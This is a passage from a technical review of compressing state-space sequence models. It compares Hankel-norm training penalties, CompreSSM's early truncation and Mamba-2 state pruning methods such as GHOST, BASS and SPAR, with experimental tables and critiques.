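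The data came from a vibration test of an F-16. A shaker on the right wing applied a force, and sensors at three places recorded the acceleration. The model had to predict the accelerations from the force, using six LRU layers with 100 modes each. Forgione and colleagues trained it once without a penalty and once with each penalty. Before any state was removed, the average fit was 84.2 without a penalty, 83.2 with the modal penalty and 83.4 with the Hankel penalty, where 100 would be a perfect prediction.

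They then counted how many of the 100 states per layer they could remove while losing less than 1% of fit. They tried both plain truncation and residualisation, which sets the removed states to their steady-state values.

| Trained with | Balanced truncation | Balanced residualisation | Modal truncation | Modal residualisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 28 | 43 | 3 | 35 |
| Modal ℓ1 | 56 | 73 | 0 | 91 |
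| Hankel nuclear norm | 89 | 91 | 18 | 76 |

With the right reduction method, either penalty roughly doubled the number of removable states. The increase from 43 to 91 is large, but smaller differences between rows mean little because each row comes from one training run and one test recording.

The zero in the modal row is probably not a mistake. This LRU writes the current input into the state before it computes the output, so a mode with λ = 0 still passes the current input to the output but keeps none of it for later steps. Modal truncation deletes that contribution, while residualisation moves it into D, with no error when λ is exactly 0. The penalty had apparently made most of the modes act as additions to D. They held no memory, but the model's output still depended on them. Their HSVs needn't be small either, since a single mode with λ = 0 has an HSV of |b||c|.

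The Hankel penalty can also fall without a layer becoming easier to reduce. Halving C halves every HSV, and so halves the penalty, but leaves each direction's share of the sum unchanged. In this network a small multilayer perceptron follows each LRU, so if D is halved too, the perceptron can double its input weights and the network computes exactly the same function as before. How easily a layer can be reduced depends on the shape of its spectrum, and here the shape did change, because in each layer the HSVs fell sharply towards zero.

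### Making the penalty affordable

Schwerdtner and colleagues tested the Hankel penalty on Long Range Arena, with layers of up to 384 coordinates. They first had to show that the penalty has a usable gradient. Suppose that two HSVs are 1 + t and 1 − t, and that training moves t through zero. The larger value is 1 + |t| and the smaller is 1 − |t|, so both have a kink at t = 0, but their sum is always 2. The general proof likewise follows smooth branches through the crossing instead of sorting the values by size, and the sum of the branches is smooth.

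The proof assumes that every HSV is positive. An HSV may not be differentiable where it reaches zero, because a single mode's HSV is proportional to |b||c|, and |c| has a kink where c changes sign. A successful penalty pushes HSVs towards zero, where the theorem's assumption fails. Other ℓ1 penalties have the same problem, and it rarely stops gradient descent from working.

The other obstacle was computation, because the penalty needs new Gramians at every training step. Schwerdtner and colleagues replace each conjugate pair of modes with a real 2-by-2 block that rotates the state by an angle α and shrinks it by a factor ρ below 1. The Gramian P then splits into 2-by-2 pieces, and each piece satisfies a small equation of its own:

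A_i P_ij A_jᵀ − P_ij + B_i B_jᵀ = 0

Each equation has only four unknowns. A layer with 384 coordinates has 192 blocks and, because the Gramians are symmetric, needs 18,528 such equations for each one. A GPU can solve these in parallel. The work of computing the Gramians therefore grows as n² rather than n³.

The blocks also keep the recurrence fast. Multiplying two of them only requires multiplying their shrink factors and adding their angles, so a parallel scan doesn't need to form the matrix products. The restriction gives up almost no generality, because this form can reproduce the outputs of any linear system after an arbitrarily small change to that system.

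With the penalty, a training epoch took 1.12 times as long on sequential MNIST, 1.15 times on Text and 1.59 times on Image. The alternative of solving each Lyapunov equation as one large linear system made training 27 times slower on MNIST and needed too many resources to run on the other two tasks.

After training, they truncated every layer so that it kept the same share of its HSV sum. The last column gives their figures for LAST, the mode-pruning method of Gwak and colleagues.

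| Task | Penalty weight | 60% removed | 80% removed | 90% removed | LAST, 80% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 81.8% | 81.4% | 51.1% | 17.4% |
| Sequential MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 99.5% | 98.9% | 87.0% | 62.4% |
| Text | 10⁻³ | 87.3% | 87.0% | 86.4% | 80.3% |
| Pathfinder | 10⁻⁸ | 65.9% | 50.5% | 49.3% | 50.0% |
| Path-X | 10⁻⁸ | 87.7% | 54.0% | 52.0% | 49.5% |

On the first three tasks, removing 80% of the states instead of 60% lowers accuracy by less than a point. With 80% removed, the same architecture trained without the penalty fell to 21.1% on Image and to near chance on MNIST. This is the fairest comparison in the paper, and the effect is very large. Inference on Image took 45% of the original time after the 80% cut.

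According to the paper's checklist, the abstract's claim that regularised layers are "up to 10× more compressible" refers to accuracy on MNIST. With 80% of the state removed, accuracy was close to 100% with the penalty and around 10% without it. Chance is 10%, so no method could have beaten the baseline by much more than a factor of ten. The claim doesn't mean that the penalty allows a state ten times smaller.

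The table's 90% column is less reliable than its 80% column. In the appendix, the medians over three training runs at 90% are 60.6% on MNIST, with a standard deviation of 17 points, and 27.7% on Image. At 80%, the medians are within about a point of the table.

The comparison with LAST is rough. Schwerdtner and colleagues read the LAST figures off plots in the paper by Gwak and colleagues. The LAST models scanned Image and Text in both directions, while the regularised ones scanned forwards only. Pruning was also harder for LAST because its models had not been prepared for it. Even so, on Text with 60% of states removed, LAST scored 88.5%, compared with 87.3% for the regularised model.

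They also tried a less compute-intensive ℓ1 penalty on the diagonal blocks, at six strengths. With 80% removed, the best of the six gave 69.9% on Image, 90.1% on MNIST and 58.7% on Text, all well below the Hankel penalty. In the aircraft experiment, the two kinds of penalty tied only when the modal one was followed by residualisation. With balanced truncation, the modal penalty allowed 56 removals rather than 91. Schwerdtner and colleagues describe balanced truncation as their only reduction method, so the ℓ1 penalty was probably at a disadvantage.

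Pathfinder hardly tests the idea, because the penalty weight chosen by grid search was 100,000 times smaller than on Text, and the HSVs looked much as they did without a penalty. Path-X used the same small weight, but its spectrum became visibly shorter, and accuracy with 60% of states removed rose from 56.1% to 87.7%. The paper does not explain the difference.

### Cutting the state during warm-up

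A penalty requires training the full-size model to the end. Chahine and colleagues avoid this with CompreSSM, which truncates the model near the start of training. They tested it on the LRU. At each scheduled cut, the algorithm reads A, B and C from each layer's current weights, computes the Gramians and then the HSVs, and finds the smallest order that keeps a share 1 − τ of the HSVs' sum. If the cut would be too small to be worthwhile, it leaves the layer alone. Otherwise, it balances the system, truncates it and writes it back into the model in diagonal form.

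Training then continues on the smaller system. On most tasks they attempt four evenly spaced cuts in the first 10% of training, while the learning rate is still rising. The tolerance τ applies anew at each cut, so if the HSVs did not change between cuts, four cuts at τ = 0.1 could discard up to 34% of the original sum.

The table compares the result with LRU models trained at the smaller size from the beginning. Each accuracy is the average of the best three of five runs, so both columns look a little better than a typical run.

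| Task | Full model | States left per layer | CompreSSM | Trained at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.5% (384 states) | 93 | 85.7% | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.5% (384 states) | 57 | 84.4% | 78.2% |
| Sequential MNIST | 97.3% (256) | 13 | 95.9% | 92.6% |
| ListOps | 49.7% (256) | 82 | 51.8% | 46.3% |
| ListOps | 49.7% (256) | 110 | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| Retrieval (AAN) | 87.3% (256) | 84 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
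| Text (IMDB) | 84.7% (192) | 95 | 82.2% | 82.7% |
| Pathfinder | 98.3% (256) | 35 | 96.6% | 97.3% |

On CIFAR-10, reducing the model to 93 states during training with CompreSSM made training 1.5 times as fast as for the full model and lost less than a point of accuracy. Training a 93-state model from the start was 1.6 times as fast but lost nearly five points. Knowledge distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one, reached 83.5% at this size. It did better than CompreSSM only when the small model was nearly as large as the one it imitated.

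CompreSSM showed no benefit on Retrieval, Text and Pathfinder, because small models trained from scratch did about as well there. MIT EECS's *New technique makes AI models leaner and faster while they’re still learning* gives this as a limit of the method, which works best where a larger state clearly improves accuracy. On Text, the LRU also began to overfit after about 8,000 steps, so Chahine and colleagues truncated it only twice, both times before step 3,000. The ListOps results are hard to interpret because CompreSSM is far ahead at 82 states and slightly behind at 110.

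One of their experiments tests whether the gain comes from choosing the right directions or merely from starting with more states. They cut a single-layer MNIST model from 256 states to 32 in four steps, deleting either the directions with the lowest HSVs, random directions or those with the highest HSVs. Deleting the lowest kept accuracy close to that of the 256-state model. Random deletion ended only slightly above a model that had 32 states throughout training. Deleting the highest caused damage that the remaining 90% of training couldn't repair. So on this task, most of the gain came from using the HSV ranking to choose which directions to delete. The test is small, with one layer and eight feature channels, but it includes a control group, which most experiments on truncated SSMs lack.

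### Will a weak direction stay weak?

The first cut usually comes after only 2.5% of training. It relies on the assumption that directions with low HSVs at that point would not have become important later. Chahine, in *CompreSSM walkthrough*, calls early pruning "predictive rather than speculative", partly because of Weyl's theorem.

The theorem only limits how far each HSV can move in one training step. This rules out sudden jumps, but small changes can add up over many steps. If each step can move an HSV by at most 0.001, two HSVs that are 0.1 apart can switch order within about 50 steps. MNIST training ran for 200,000 steps, so the theorem permits any ordering by the end.

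Chahine and colleagues acknowledge that theory can't guarantee that the Hankel singular values (HSVs) will keep a stable order or that the weak directions will stay weak. They observed both on MNIST, Text, CIFAR-10 and ListOps, in layers with 8 to 64 states. After a short initial reshuffle, the large HSVs kept their ranks and the small ones stayed far below them. The main experiments start from larger layers, with 192 to 384 states.

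Their method of tracking the HSVs may also hide changes in order. If their matching algorithm minimises only the total distance between old and new values, pairing them by rank is always an optimal answer. The order would then appear stable even if two directions had swapped places. The risk is greatest in the plots for larger layers, which show HSVs sampled thousands of steps apart. Comparing the subspaces spanned by the weak directions at different times would be a better test.

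Changing when the cuts happen gives more persuasive evidence. On MNIST, Chahine and colleagues made the same four cuts in five training windows, the earliest in the first 20,000 steps and the latest between steps 150,000 and 170,000. All five reached nearly the same best accuracy. If important directions often started out weak, the early cuts should have done worse. A network that relearned whatever it had lost could also produce this result, but the random deletions show that relearning has limits on this task. The number of cuts used to go from 256 to 32 states, which ranged from one to sixteen, also made little difference.

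### Which approach works better?

Chahine and colleagues also trained an LRU with the Hankel nuclear norm penalty on sequential MNIST. Training was about 16 times slower. Before truncation, accuracy was 95.9% with the penalty and 97.3% without it. After truncation to 13 states, the penalized model had 91.7% accuracy, compared with 95.9% for CompreSSM. MIT EECS puts CompreSSM's combined speed advantage at more than 40 times. However, Schwerdtner and colleagues report much better results for the penalty on the same task, with training only 12% slower and 98.9% accuracy with about 26 coordinates per layer.

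The two experiments have little in common apart from the penalty:

| | Chahine and colleagues | Schwerdtner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 1 | 4 |
| Feature channels | 8 | 128 |
| State coordinates per layer | 256 | 128 |
| Penalty weight | 0.1 | 0.00001 |

The penalty weight is the most likely reason for the lower accuracy. Chahine and colleagues say they took their value of 0.1 from Forgione and colleagues, but the aircraft experiment used 0.01 and a different kind of loss. Schwerdtner and colleagues tuned the weight for each task and chose one 10,000 times smaller for MNIST. For example, an LRU mode with λ = 0.999 and learned weights of 1 has an HSV of about 22. With a penalty weight of 0.1, this single mode adds 2.2 to the loss, almost as much as the loss from guessing at random among the ten digits (2.3). With a penalty weight of 0.00001, it adds 0.0002. The heavier penalty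 therefore strongly discourages slow modes, on a task that requires the model to remember 784 pixels. Cutting the model from 256 states to 28 lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, which shows that the penalty did shorten the spectrum and that most of the accuracy loss happened before the cut.

The slowdown depends partly on how large the rest of the model is. Chahine and colleagues measured 3.4 milliseconds for an ordinary training step with 256 states, so the penalty added roughly 50 milliseconds if it slowed training 16-fold. An ordinary step takes longer in a network with more layers and channels, so the same 50 milliseconds would slow it by a smaller factor. Their state is also twice as large, so each eigenvalue calculation takes about eight times as much work. They also found dense matrix operations unstable on the GPU above about 200 states, and computed the HSVs for CompreSSM on the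 CPU. If they computed the penalty there too, every training step would have included a transfer between processors.

The rotation blocks explain less of the gap than one might expect, because the closed formula Chahine and colleagues used for a diagonal A also takes only n² operations, and both groups then have to find eigenvalues. The Gramian formula printed for this experiment lacks the complex conjugates that LRU multipliers require. If the code follows it, the penalty was not the sum of the HSVs.

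CompreSSM would keep some of its speed advantage even if the penalty were better implemented, because most of its training runs on a small state, while a penalised model stays at full size until the end. The claim about accuracy has much weaker support, since it depends on one untuned penalty weight and a very small model. Neither paper compares the two methods on the same network with a tuned penalty.

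### Does a short spectrum reveal unused state?

With 80% of the state removed, the penalised MNIST model scored 98.9%, which shows that about 26 coordinates per layer are enough for the task in this architecture. This doesn't show that the ordinary model had 102 unused coordinates in each layer, since its accuracy fell to chance when Schwerdtner and colleagues deleted that many. The penalty produced different weights, which used the state differently. There is no simple way to convert the ordinary model into the penalised one after training, because a change of coordinates leaves the HSVs unchanged. Schwerdtner and colleagues therefore list pre-trained models as outside the method's scope.

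The Pathfinder results support the same point with a model that was hard to truncate. With about 51 coordinates left per layer, the model of Schwerdtner and colleagues performed at chance, while an LRU that Chahine and colleagues trained at that size from the start scored 97.9%. The recurrences differ, but both networks have six layers and 192 feature channels. The first model's long spectrum is therefore a property of that model and is weak evidence of how much memory the task needs.

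Yu and colleagues consider fast HSV decay a defect, so they would expect short spectra to hurt performance. The aircraft models did lose about a point of fit, and the heavily penalised LRU lost 1.4 points. But models with short spectra still reached good accuracy on MNIST and Text, so the loss can be small when the penalty is light.

If accuracy holds up after CompreSSM deletes a direction during training, then the model could learn the task without that direction. This doesn't show that the direction would have done nothing in the finished model, because the remaining directions had most of training to take over its function.

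In the variant of CompreSSM that stops removing states when held-out accuracy drops, the final number of states can be a poor measure of how many the task needs. On MNIST, runs that differed only in their random seed stopped at between 15 and 230 states. The run with 15 states still reached 96.8% accuracy, so the task can't have required 230. Chahine and colleagues attribute the spread to the stopping rule, which reacts to chance fluctuations in held-out accuracy, and suggest that some runs may also be intrinsically more compressible than others.

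An auditor can't use either method to identify which directions of a finished model are idle. It is simpler, for anyone who can influence training, to train with a penalty or early cuts and deploy only the truncated model. The deployed model then lacks the deleted directions, so nobody has to prove that they were harmless.

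## How are directions ranked when the dynamics depend on the input?

The Gramians of an S5 or LRU layer depend only on its weights, so anyone with the weights can compute the layer's Hankel singular values (HSVs) without choosing an input text. Mamba has no fixed list of HSVs because it is selective, meaning that its matrices depend on the input. A different sentence produces different matrices and possibly a different ranking of directions.

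### A new set of singular values at every token

For one fixed text, a Mamba layer is a linear system whose matrices change from step to step:

x(k+1) = A_k x(k) + B_k u(k)

y(k) = C_k x(k)

An input at step j affects the output at a later step i with weight C_i A_{i−1} ⋯ A_{j+1} B_j. In an LTI layer, this weight depends only on the gap between i and j, so each row of the Hankel matrix is a shifted copy of the row above. In Mamba, the weight also depends on the tokens in between.

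The division into past and future still works, though. For any step k, we can collect the weights that link inputs before k to outputs from k onwards. This matrix has its own singular values, which replace the HSVs at that step. The state still stands between past and future, so two Gramians are again enough to compute them:

P_{k+1} = A_k P_k A_k* + B_k B_k*

Q_k = A_k* Q_{k+1} A_k + C_k* C_k

The singular values at step k are the square roots of the eigenvalues of P_k Q_k. Balancing for time-varying systems goes back to Shokoohi, Silverman and Van Dooren in 1983, and Sandberg and Rantzer also studied it in 2004.

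In a simple example, the state has one coordinate, the write and read weights are 1, and the multiplier is 0.9 at every step except one, where a token that ends a passage lowers it to 0.1. Far from that token, the singular value is 5.26, as in the LTI case. Just before and just after the token's update, it is 2.35. One step before it first reaches 2.35, it has already fallen to 3.12, because Q_k depends on future outputs and the reset will shorten the present state's effect on them. A model generating text can't compute Q_k as it goes because it hasn't produced the future tokens yet.

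The LTI error bound doesn't apply when the matrices depend on the input. Its proof uses one pair of Lyapunov equations that holds at every step, but the coordinates that balance an input-dependent system at one token generally don't balance it at the next. Even a bound for one text would guarantee less than the LTI bound does for an LRU, because it would cover changes to u with the matrices held fixed, and in Mamba changing the input also changes the matrices.

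One could instead look for a single P and Q that satisfy the Lyapunov equations as inequalities for every possible input. Chahine and colleagues reject this option as too constraining, since such matrices may not exist and are hard to compute if they do. The matrices could also be uninformative. With one coordinate and a write weight of 1, a multiplier of 0.9 requires P to be at least 5.26. If a single rare token raises the multiplier to 0.999, P must be at least 500 for every text.

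Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*, run a backward recurrence like the one for Q_k through Mamba's matrices to score how strongly each token affects later states and outputs. Their score ranks tokens, so it can't identify state directions to delete.

### Counting the directions in use

If the system's matrices don't depend on the input, the rank of the past-to-future matrix is the smallest state dimension that suffices at step k, as the Hankel operator's rank is for an LTI layer. *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* (Parnichkun, Tumma et al., 2025) uses this rank to measure how much of its memory a trained model uses. For selective models, the rank is only a lower bound on the required state dimension, because the smaller system that attains it may need updates that depend on tokens the model hasn't read yet.

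In floating-point arithmetic, almost every matrix has full rank, so Parnichkun and colleagues use two approximate counts. The first is the number of singular values above a chosen tolerance. The second is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after they are divided by their sum. This second count is 100 for 100 equal values and 1.37 for the LTI example with HSVs of 5.98 and 0.62, which has one dominant direction and a weak second one.

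They tested the measure on associative recall, in which a model reads a list of key-value pairs and must return the value for each key it is asked about. They used three kinds of linear attention, which have recurrences like Mamba-2's, and ordinary softmax attention. Effective state-size per pair correlated with accuracy much more strongly than nominal state size per pair. Some models had enough nominal state for the task but left most of it unused and failed.

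Effective state-size also partly indicated how far a layer could shrink. Parnichkun and colleagues trained smaller layers to imitate recurrent layers with a nominal state-size of 256. At every smaller size they tried, the imitation was worse when the original layer had a higher effective state-size.

On real text, the count changes with the content. In Falcon Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter language model, it drops at tokens that mark the end of a passage, much as the singular value did in the reset example. Parnichkun and colleagues trained four models of a billion parameters each under identical conditions. The models whose effective state-size changed more at separator tokens were better at recall, measured by predicting word pairs that had already occurred in the text.

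A count of directions doesn't identify which ones to keep, and two consecutive tokens may both have a count of 12 but with different directions. Compression requires choosing one set of directions for all tokens, so the methods below all replace the changing matrices with some kind of average.

### Averaging the dynamics

Chahine and colleagues extended CompreSSM, their method of truncating during training, to Mamba. They run the model on data and record the average write map, read map and step size of each channel. These averages define an LTI system for the channel, which they balance and truncate in the usual way. The model still computes its write and read vectors from each token, and a stored transformation converts them to the reduced coordinates.

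Averaging the step size preserves the total decay of the state over a sequence. If the multiplier is 0.99 on half the tokens and 0.1 on the other half, one step of each kind retains 9.9% of the state. The constant multiplier computed from the average step size is 0.315, which also retains 9.9% over two steps. Averaging the multipliers instead would give 0.545, which retains 30%.

The average write vector is a worse summary because opposite writes cancel. If half the tokens write +1 to a coordinate and the other half write −1, the average is zero. The coordinate is then unreachable in the averaged system and has a Hankel singular value of zero, even though its value distinguishes the two kinds of token. Chahine and colleagues warn that the averaged system may be unstable, unreachable or unobservable, and suggest adjusting its matrices in those cases.

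On the Text task, the method shrank the average state from 128 coordinates per channel to about 12 when each cut could discard at most 0.1% of the sum of the HSVs. Accuracy stayed competitive with that of uncompressed models. Training took about as long as for a model with 16 coordinates throughout, and roughly a quarter as long as for the full model.

This result is weak evidence for the ranking. Deleting random directions did about as well on average, though results varied more between runs. Mamba's accuracy on Text hardly depends on its state dimension, and its accuracy on CIFAR was stable between 8 and 128 coordinates, so even a good ranking could make little difference.

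The short spectrum may also come more from Mamba's design than from what the model learned. Parnichkun and colleagues describe the layer's coordinates as starting with decay rates in the proportions 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the first coordinate retains 99% of its value at each step, the 128th retains only 28%. The coordinates also do not oscillate, and non-oscillating modes overlap heavily, which makes HSVs decay fast. Parnichkun and colleagues found that the effective state-size of untrained Mamba layers did not grow steadily with the number of coordinates.

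### Gramians from activations

Computing Gramians from averaged matrices loses any information that cancels out in the average. An empirical Gramian avoids this by averaging later. It is computed by running the model on sample data and measuring how strongly each state direction is excited and how strongly it affects the output. *GHOST* (Menezes and Kyrillidis, 2026) applies the idea to Mamba-2 and credits it to work on nonlinear control systems, including a 2002 paper by Lall, Marsden and Glavaški.

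Mamba-2 has a simpler recurrence than Mamba but a larger state. Each layer splits its features into heads, and each head stores a matrix H with one row per feature and N columns, where N is usually 128. The update is

H(t) = a(t) H(t−1) + u(t) B(t)ᵀ

y(t) = H(t) C(t) + D u(t)

Here a(t) is a single number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the whole matrix, B(t) is the write vector and C(t) is the read vector. Heads in the same group share B and C, so reducing N means removing the same columns from every head in the group. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the state takes up about 100 MB, which the hardware must load and store for every generated token.

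GHOST scores each column i by combining controllability and observability. It measures controllability by the squared entries of H in that column, which are the diagonal of the state's uncentered covariance. It measures observability by the second derivative of the output energy with respect to the state, which is C_i² for column i. The score is the square root of the average of H_i² C_i² over tokens, heads and features.

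Menezes and Kyrillidis leave the effect on later outputs out of the observability term, on the grounds that the state decays. Averaging over all tokens reduces the effect of this omission. If a column holds a fact for 50 tokens before the model reads it, the product H_i² C_i² is large at the read, and the average includes that token. But a fact that the model reads at one token in a thousand adds very little to the average.

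The squared score of a single column is proportional to the error that deleting it causes in the layer's output, because deleting column i removes exactly H_i C_i. When several columns are deleted, their errors can add up or cancel. As with modal truncation, a separate score for each coordinate can't account for this.

GHOST prunes one layer at a time and recomputes the activations before scoring the next, so it scores later layers on the inputs they will receive from the pruned layers before them. Menezes and Kyrillidis calibrated it on 128 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured perplexity on the same dataset. The unpruned 1.3-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 13.17.

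| Score used to choose columns | 10% removed | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHOST: state and read strength | 13.24 | 13.51 | 14.23 | 16.16 | 25.07 |
| State strength only | 13.26 | 13.64 | 14.56 | 16.71 | 2158 |
| Read strength only | 13.37 | 14.23 | 16.16 | 19.83 | 33.12 |
| Gradient of the loss | 13.18 | 13.26 | 13.94 | 4255 | 4690 |
| Size of the weights | 427.7 | 22.39 | 29.34 | 39.96 | 69.49 |
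| No score (random deletion) | 13.52 | 15.04 | 17.77 | 30.14 | 64.21 |

The combined score beats both of its parts at every pruning level, but with up to 70% removed, most of the benefit comes from state strength alone. The gradient method does slightly better with up to 50% removed, then gets much worse. It also needs 45 GB of GPU memory, while GHOST needs 15 GB. Ranking by weight size does worse than random deletion, and Menezes and Kyrillidis found no positive correlation between weight size and their measured score across the model's 6,144 columns.

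With half the columns removed, perplexity rose by 3.2 in the smallest model (130 million parameters) and by 0.7 in the largest (2.7 billion), with an average of 1.6 over five sizes. Menezes and Kyrillidis also report that GHOST generalizes to code and mathematics better than the alternatives do, but the evidence for this is weak. On four-choice elementary mathematics questions, where random guessing would give 25%, the model pruned with GHOST scored 25.7% and the unpruned model scored 21.4%. The model pruned by weight size, which had a perplexity of 29, also scored 25.7%.

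### Rotating the state of Mamba-2

GHOST can only keep or delete the columns that training produced. Keeping the existing coordinates makes sense in most SSMs, because a rotation would destroy the diagonal form. In Mamba-2, however, every column of H shrinks by the same factor a(t), and scaling by a single number commutes with rotation. We can therefore describe the state by any N independent combinations of its columns without changing the form of the update.

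*Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression* (Shang, Cao and Han, 2026) uses this property in a method called BASS. The method chooses r directions, stores them as the orthonormal columns of a matrix V, and replaces B(t) with VᵀB(t) and C(t) with VᵀC(t), so the new state has r columns instead of N. When r = N, perplexity is unchanged. When r < N, the kept and deleted directions do not affect each other, so for given inputs the layer's output loses exactly the deleted directions' contribution.

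The model computes B and C through a nonlinear activation, so the rotation can't be merged into the weights and must run at every token, though it takes little computation. When generating 128 texts at once, the smallest model ran 1.6 times as fast with half the state and 2.2 times as fast with a quarter of it. When generating one text at a time, two of the larger models became 6 to 10% slower.

To choose the directions, BASS averages the write and read vectors over four passages of 1,024 tokens:

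W_c = average of B(t)B(t)ᵀ

W_o = average of C(t)C(t)ᵀ

Unlike GHOST's scores, the matrices BASS uses are full, so they record which columns the model writes and reads together. BASS treats them as the Gramians P and Q, computes singular values as in ordinary balancing, and keeps the subspace corresponding to the r largest values.

Shang and colleagues call this balanced truncation, but it departs from the textbook method because W_c and W_o leave out decay. All directions in a head decay equally, so this matters less than it would in S5, and if a(t) were constant, it would only rescale both matrices. But W_c also omits how writes accumulate. Suppose a(t) is 0.9 and the input is constant. A direction that receives +1 at every token builds up to 10, while one that receives +1 and −1 in turn stays near 0.5 in magnitude, yet both have an entry of 1 in W_c.

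The second is the projection. Textbook balanced truncation uses one set of vectors to compute the kept coordinates and another to turn them back into a state. BASS uses the same vectors for both, so it projects orthogonally onto the balanced subspace. The difference can be large. Suppose a state has two columns, with W_c = diag(4, 1), and the output at every token is their sum, so C is always (1, 1). Textbook truncation then needs only one coordinate, the sum, to reproduce the output without error. The subspace it keeps is the line through (4, 1). Projecting orthogonally onto that line changes the effective read vector from (1, 1) to (1.18, 0.29), which causes an error of 12% of the output energy. The singular values don't reflect this error, since the second one is zero. In Mamba-2, using both sets of vectors would take no more computation per token.

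Shang and colleagues ran a control experiment on four of the models that makes it clearer how much the balanced ranking contributes. They repeated the truncation using the leading directions of W_c alone, the leading directions of W_o alone, and random directions. The table gives the rise in perplexity with a quarter of the state kept.

| Parameters | Both matrices | Write only | Read only | Random |
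|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 25.4% | 28.6% | 34.7% | diverged |
| 370 million | 20.3% | 22.5% | 60.1% | 240% |
| 780 million | 9.0% | 12.6% | 12.7% | 348% |
| 1.3 billion | 22.7% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 206% |

Ranking by both Gramians is best in every row, but only by two to five points over ranking by write strength alone. With half the state kept, the lead shrinks to about a point or less, and for the largest of these models, ranking by read strength alone is slightly better. So any sensible set of rotated directions does far better than a random one, and combining the two Gramians helps a little more.

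### A state dominated by a running average

Shang and colleagues also found that in a typical head of trained Mamba-2 models, a single direction held between 87% and 93% of the state's energy. Their measure of this concentration, an effective rank, equals 1 when one direction holds all the energy. Its median across heads was between 1.16 and 1.33, depending on the model.

That dominant direction points almost the same way as the layer's average write vector, with a median cosine of 0.88 to 0.95. Individual writes vary much more, since the cosine between consecutive ones is only about 0.5. The shared part of the writes accumulates from token to token and the rest partly cancels, so the largest component of the state is close to a running average. Shang and colleagues argue that such an average summarises the context but doesn't record which key goes with which value.

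The output depends on many more directions than one would infer from the state's energy. Ranking by state energy alone therefore favours the average over the details. This also casts doubt on CompreSSM's averaged system, which uses that average as its write vector.

No selection of the original columns reproduces the balanced subspace well. In the smallest model, the best 32 balanced directions held a median of 96.6% of the sum of squared HSVs, compared with 70.0% for the best ranking of individual columns. These percentages describe the product of W_c and W_o, not the share of the output that BASS preserves, which differs because of the orthogonal projection.

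### Giving some layers more state than others

Effective rank varies much more between layers than between heads in the same layer. In most layers nearly all heads have an effective rank close to 1, but in a few early and middle layers some heads reach 12.8. Shang and colleagues therefore add a second method, SPAR, which divides a fixed total number of directions among the layers. It starts every layer at a small minimum and repeatedly adds one direction to the layer where doing so most reduces the discarded sum of squared HSVs.

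Suppose one layer has squared Hankel singular values of 10, 0.1 and 0.05, another has 3, 2 and 1, and we can keep four directions in total. Keeping two in each layer would discard squared values that sum to 1.05. SPAR keeps one in the first layer and three in the second, which reduces the discarded sum to 0.15.

The rule compares raw values between layers, which LAST avoids because later normalisation may undo differences in scale. SPAR still worked well in practice. The table gives averages over the same five model sizes that Menezes and Kyrillidis used, and Shang and colleagues ran GHOST themselves for the comparison. Passkey recall is the pruned model's recall of a five-digit number hidden in 512 tokens, as a share of the unpruned model's recall.

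| State kept | Method | Rise in perplexity | Change on LAMBADA (points) | Passkey recall retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | GHOST | 1.6 | −10.9 | 67% |
| 50% | BASS, same rank in every layer | 0.8 | −8.7 | 69% |
| 50% | BASS with SPAR | 0.3 | −8.8 | 97% |
| 50% | BASS with SPAR-R | 0.3 | −5.1 | 94% |
| 25% | GHOST | 111 | −28.6 | 1% |
| 25% | BASS, same rank in every layer | 3.0 | −23.4 | 5% |
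| 25% | BASS with SPAR | 1.3 | −24.8 | 77% |
| 25% | BASS with SPAR-R | 1.7 | −11.2 | 56% |

GHOST's average of 111 comes mainly from one model, whose perplexity rose from 18 to 460. The median rise was 13.5, still far above the others.

When only a quarter of the state is kept, giving every layer 32 directions nearly eliminates passkey recall, while SPAR retains 77% of it with the same total number of directions. SPAR used only Wikipedia text, so it wasn't tuned to the passkey task. On LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, SPAR is slightly worse than equal ranks, although its perplexity is much better.

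SPAR-R is meant to fix that. It shrinks one layer at a time to eight directions, measures the loss on held-out LAMBADA passages, and guarantees the six most sensitive layers at least the average rank. This recovers much of the LAMBADA accuracy, but the extra directions have to come from other layers. In the smallest model, layers 19 and 20 matter most for LAMBADA, while layers 4, 10 and 14 matter most for passkey recall. With a quarter of the state kept, SPAR-R raised that model's LAMBADA accuracy from 22% to 35% but lowered its passkey recall from 43% to zero. Plain SPAR also had lower perplexity in four of the five models at this state size, although Shang and colleagues describe SPAR-R as the best throughout.

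Shang and colleagues identified the layers that matter most for passkey recall by reducing one layer at a time to eight directions and leaving the rest intact. In the smallest model, this lowered recall by 67 percentage points for layer 4, 45 for layer 14 and 34 for layer 10, and by at most 5 for any other layer. In each model, the most sensitive layer also had the flattest or second-flattest spectrum, which explains why SPAR gave it more state. When they shuffled SPAR's ranks among the layers, recall fell to 3% or less in every model.

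A further experiment on the smallest model kept a quarter of the total state and varied only how much of it went to those three layers, with the rest divided equally among the others:

| Directions in each of the three layers | Passkey recall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0% | 31.61 |
| 64 | 8% | 29.20 |
| 96 | 43% | 28.61 |
| 112 | 52% | 28.67 |

Increasing the number of directions kept from 64 to 112 changes perplexity by only 2%, but raises recall about sixfold, from 8 to 50 of 96 hidden numbers. Perplexity alone would therefore give little reason to prefer either allocation. The extra directions rank 65th to 112th out of 128 in their layers, so a cutoff that kept the top half of each of those layers would have deleted them all.

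## Does the ranking stay the same from one input to the next?

GHOST and BASS score Mamba-2's state on a sample of text and delete the same columns or directions for every later text. This is safe only if the parts that matter little on the sample also matter little on other texts. In *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, Bhattacharya (2026) tested this assumption one mode at a time. Most of the tests use the original Mamba, where a short calculation gives the exact error a deletion causes in a layer's output.

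### The exact error from dropping modes

Each channel of a Mamba layer has 16 modes and a single input u(t). Mode i updates as follows:

x_i(t) = exp(Δ(t) a_i) x_i(t−1) + Δ(t) B_i(t) u(t)

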